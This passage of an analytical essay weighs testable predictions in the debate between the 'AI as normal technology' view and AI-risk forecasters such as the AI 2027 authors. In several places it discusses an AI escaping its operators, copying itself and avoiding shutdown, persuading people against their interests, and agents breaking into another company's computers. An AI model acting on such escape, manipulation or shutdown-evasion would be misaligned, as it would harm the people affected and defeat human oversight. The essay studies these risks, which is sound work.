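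But even Alexander expects only a limited improvement. He makes three rough guesses at how good a forecaster could be, based on past advances in forecasting and chess. Suppose a prediction market gives a 50 per cent chance to something that will happen. On his guesses, the best possible AI would on average give it between 54 and 62 per cent. Alexander would find that exciting, while Narayanan and Kapoor could say that a four-point lead isn't "meaningful". They never said how large a meaningful lead would be, so it would be better to agree on a figure before AI forecasters pull ahead.

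A small lead would also be hard to detect. In the spring tournament, the margin of error on the bots' score was about ±3.6 points over 99 questions. Margins of error shrink with the square root of the number of questions, so narrowing it to ±2 points would take about 320 questions ($99 \times (3.6/2)^2$), or more than three tournaments of that size. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) said in November that AI forecasters "now equal or beat" top humans on traditional questions, but the Metaculus results support "equal" much better than "beat".

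He also lists kinds of forecasting in which AI is less proven, such as estimating how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. These conditional forecasts may matter more to the dispute about control than predicting who wins the election, because a system planning to escape its operators would have to judge how they would respond to each possible move.

### Persuading people against their interests

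The persuasion prediction is harder to test. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that experiments usually ask people to give up little or nothing. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, for example, measured in some tests only whether people believed a claim after talking to an AI, and in others whether they would donate a £20 bonus to charity. Many people give to charity anyway, so a donation is weak evidence that an AI could talk them into something dangerous.

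Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues came closer in 2025, in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*. People took a quiz for money while either a language model or another person, also paid to succeed, tried to steer their answers. The model was more persuasive, even when it argued for wrong answers that cost people part of their bonus. This is some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor. But the human persuaders were not trained professionals, and the quiz-takers lost very little. They also didn't know the advice was bad, so the study didn't test whether a model can get people to do something they know will harm them, although a fraudster only needs to mislead them.

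Researchers can't ethically test whether an AI could talk people out of their life savings. Records of real fraud could help, but they rarely show how many attempts failed or how a skilled human would have done with the same victims. The persuasion prediction may therefore remain unresolved long after the forecasting one is settled.

### Whether the normal technology view can fail

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the effects of AI to be slow even if its capabilities advance quickly, so a new model's performance is not much of a test of their view. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that a breakthrough announced tomorrow shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of it. This rule would look like special pleading from critics who demand evidence from advocates if it covered only unfavourable news, but they apply it in both directions. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people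 in 2025 and interest in their essay surged, they told their new sympathisers that the disappointment was a poor reason to agree.

This defends their economic claim well, but not their safety claim. Their case for control depends partly on AI not becoming much more capable than the people using it. A model that could persuade almost anyone of almost anything would weaken that case as soon as it appeared, even if adoption was slow. So some breakthroughs should count against them. They nearly accept this when they say they are more likely to be wrong if AI starts to improve itself.

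The guide also makes the forecasting prediction harder to refute by noting that better data, training and AI-assisted research can raise the limit on human forecasting. That is reasonable, but a human team that could consult the bot it was competing against would seldom lose by much. The prediction is a fair test only if the team is limited to the "simple automated tools" in the original essay.

Narayanan and Kapoor made a firmer commitment in November 2025 in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), a joint statement with three of the *AI 2027* forecasters. They wrote that the normal technology view will have failed or stopped being useful if anyone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade. They define strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and do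 virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply.

Evidence could therefore refute the view by about 2035. But strong AGI is a demanding standard, and a system could be dangerous without meeting it, for instance if it were excellent at hacking but couldn't reliably book a flight. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years, which nobody can check soon. The clearest tests of their view may come too late for anyone deciding what to do about AI now.

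### The *AI 2027* timetable

Advocates have committed to earlier dates. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes a scenario in which AI overtakes the best human programmers in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Its most startling predictions are not yet due. The title overstates the forecasters' confidence, since they considered 2027 plausible but their median estimates were later. The table shows the year by which each forecaster gave strong AGI a 50% chance of arriving.

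| Forecaster | Median in April 2025 | Median in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2028 | 2030 |
| Eli Lifland | 2031 | 2035 |
| Thomas Larsen | 2031 | 2033 |

The forecasters postponed all three medians by two to four years within seven months, which they attributed to events and to improvements in their model. If they kept postponing the date at that rate, it would never arrive, but one revision doesn't establish a pattern. They also published both sets of dates, so others can easily hold them to account.

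Kokotajlo has a longer record, which includes his 2021 essay "What 2026 looks like". Narayanan and Kapoor, who have little reason to flatter him, call its technical predictions "eerily accurate". They say its predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, and he conceded this in a podcast discussion with one of them. The essay gave AI-powered propaganda a large role, and the guide lists election manipulation among the dangers people wrongly expected soon.

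This record should make people take Kokotajlo's capability forecasts seriously and be more careful with the rest of *AI 2027*. Whether AI takes over depends partly on whether companies and governments hand it control, which is a social question. Narayanan and Kapoor have made the opposite mistake by underestimating how quickly AI would improve at hacking.

### Testing a claim about extinction

The advocates' central claim, made by Yudkowsky and Soares, is that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence. Critics complain that nobody can safely test this claim, because no disaster that people survive could confirm it. Time passing without a superintelligence can't refute it either.

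Other claims about disasters have the same difficulty, but people can still test parts of them. An engineer who says that a bridge will collapse under a heavy lorry can load a sample of the steel and measure how far it bends, without sending a lorry across. *AI 2027* similarly treats some benchmarks, such as RE-Bench and HCAST, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. If AI got top scores on these for years and laboratories still couldn't automate their research, that would count against the forecast. It also expects methods of control other than alignment to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so its forecasters should become less worried if such methods keep working on much stronger systems. Alexander has accepted a levelling-off in forecasting as evidence for the other side.

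Most of these signs concern how capable AI will become and how soon, and fewer concern whether a superintelligence would want to kill people or would succeed if it tried. An advocate could get every prediction about timing wrong without changing their belief in eventual extinction. The complaint is unfair to advocates who publish timetables, but it has force against the conditional claim on its own.

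### Looking for tests together

The two sides have also looked for tests together. At a two-day workshop in July 2025, Kapoor, Larsen and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini tried to find near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised that they couldn't. According to the joint statement, this was hard because both sides thought AI might beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and neither would be very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. Neither result would therefore show which side is right.

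Some of the expectations both sides shared already look doubtful. They agreed that before strong AGI, AI would mostly be a tool and couldn't work on its own for long periods. In May 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues discussed Google's report that its agents had built an operating system for about $900. They criticised the report for leaving out the code and logs, but acknowledged "mounting evidence" that teams of agents can do certain tasks with little or no help for very long periods. Both sides also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. De Neufville noted that by August 2026, language models were solving important open problems in mathematics. The meaning of "independently" is debatable, but progress faster than both sides expected is a bigger problem for the side that was counting on more time.

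They also agreed in the statement that alignment is unsolved, that tests often miss misalignment, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and limit its power accordingly. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore accept some caution about AI that they wouldn't apply to most machines. But security engineers are similarly cautious about unfamiliar software and new employees, and this caution is much milder than a fear of extinction.

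The Forecasting Research Institute had already brought together people who disagreed even more. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues, describes how 22 people, some of them experts in the field who were worried about AI and the others sceptics who were mainly superforecasters, looked for the questions due to resolve by 2030 that would most change their minds. The median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 per cent in the worried group and 0.12 per cent among the sceptics. Neither group moved much towards the other, and they expected the answer to one of the best questions to close the gap by only about one percentage point.

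One of the main questions was whether METR or a similar body would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The July break-in doesn't clearly settle this, since the agents got into another company's computers but OpenAI could still deactivate its prototype.

Arithmetic helps explain why such evidence rarely brings the groups together. Suppose something happens that is twice as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent should raise it to 33 per cent, and someone who put it at 0.12 per cent should raise it to 0.24 per cent. Both have doubled their odds, but the gap between their estimates has grown. To bring the sceptic up to 20 per cent, the evidence would have to be about 200 times as likely if a catastrophe was coming as if it wasn't, and few events before 2030 could provide evidence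 that strong.

The groups agreed much more about the long run. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the worried group 40 per cent, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon and how suddenly things would go wrong.

Past accuracy doesn't yet show which group to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and experts made predictions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The experts were much more worried about AI than the superforecasters were. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked the 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall.
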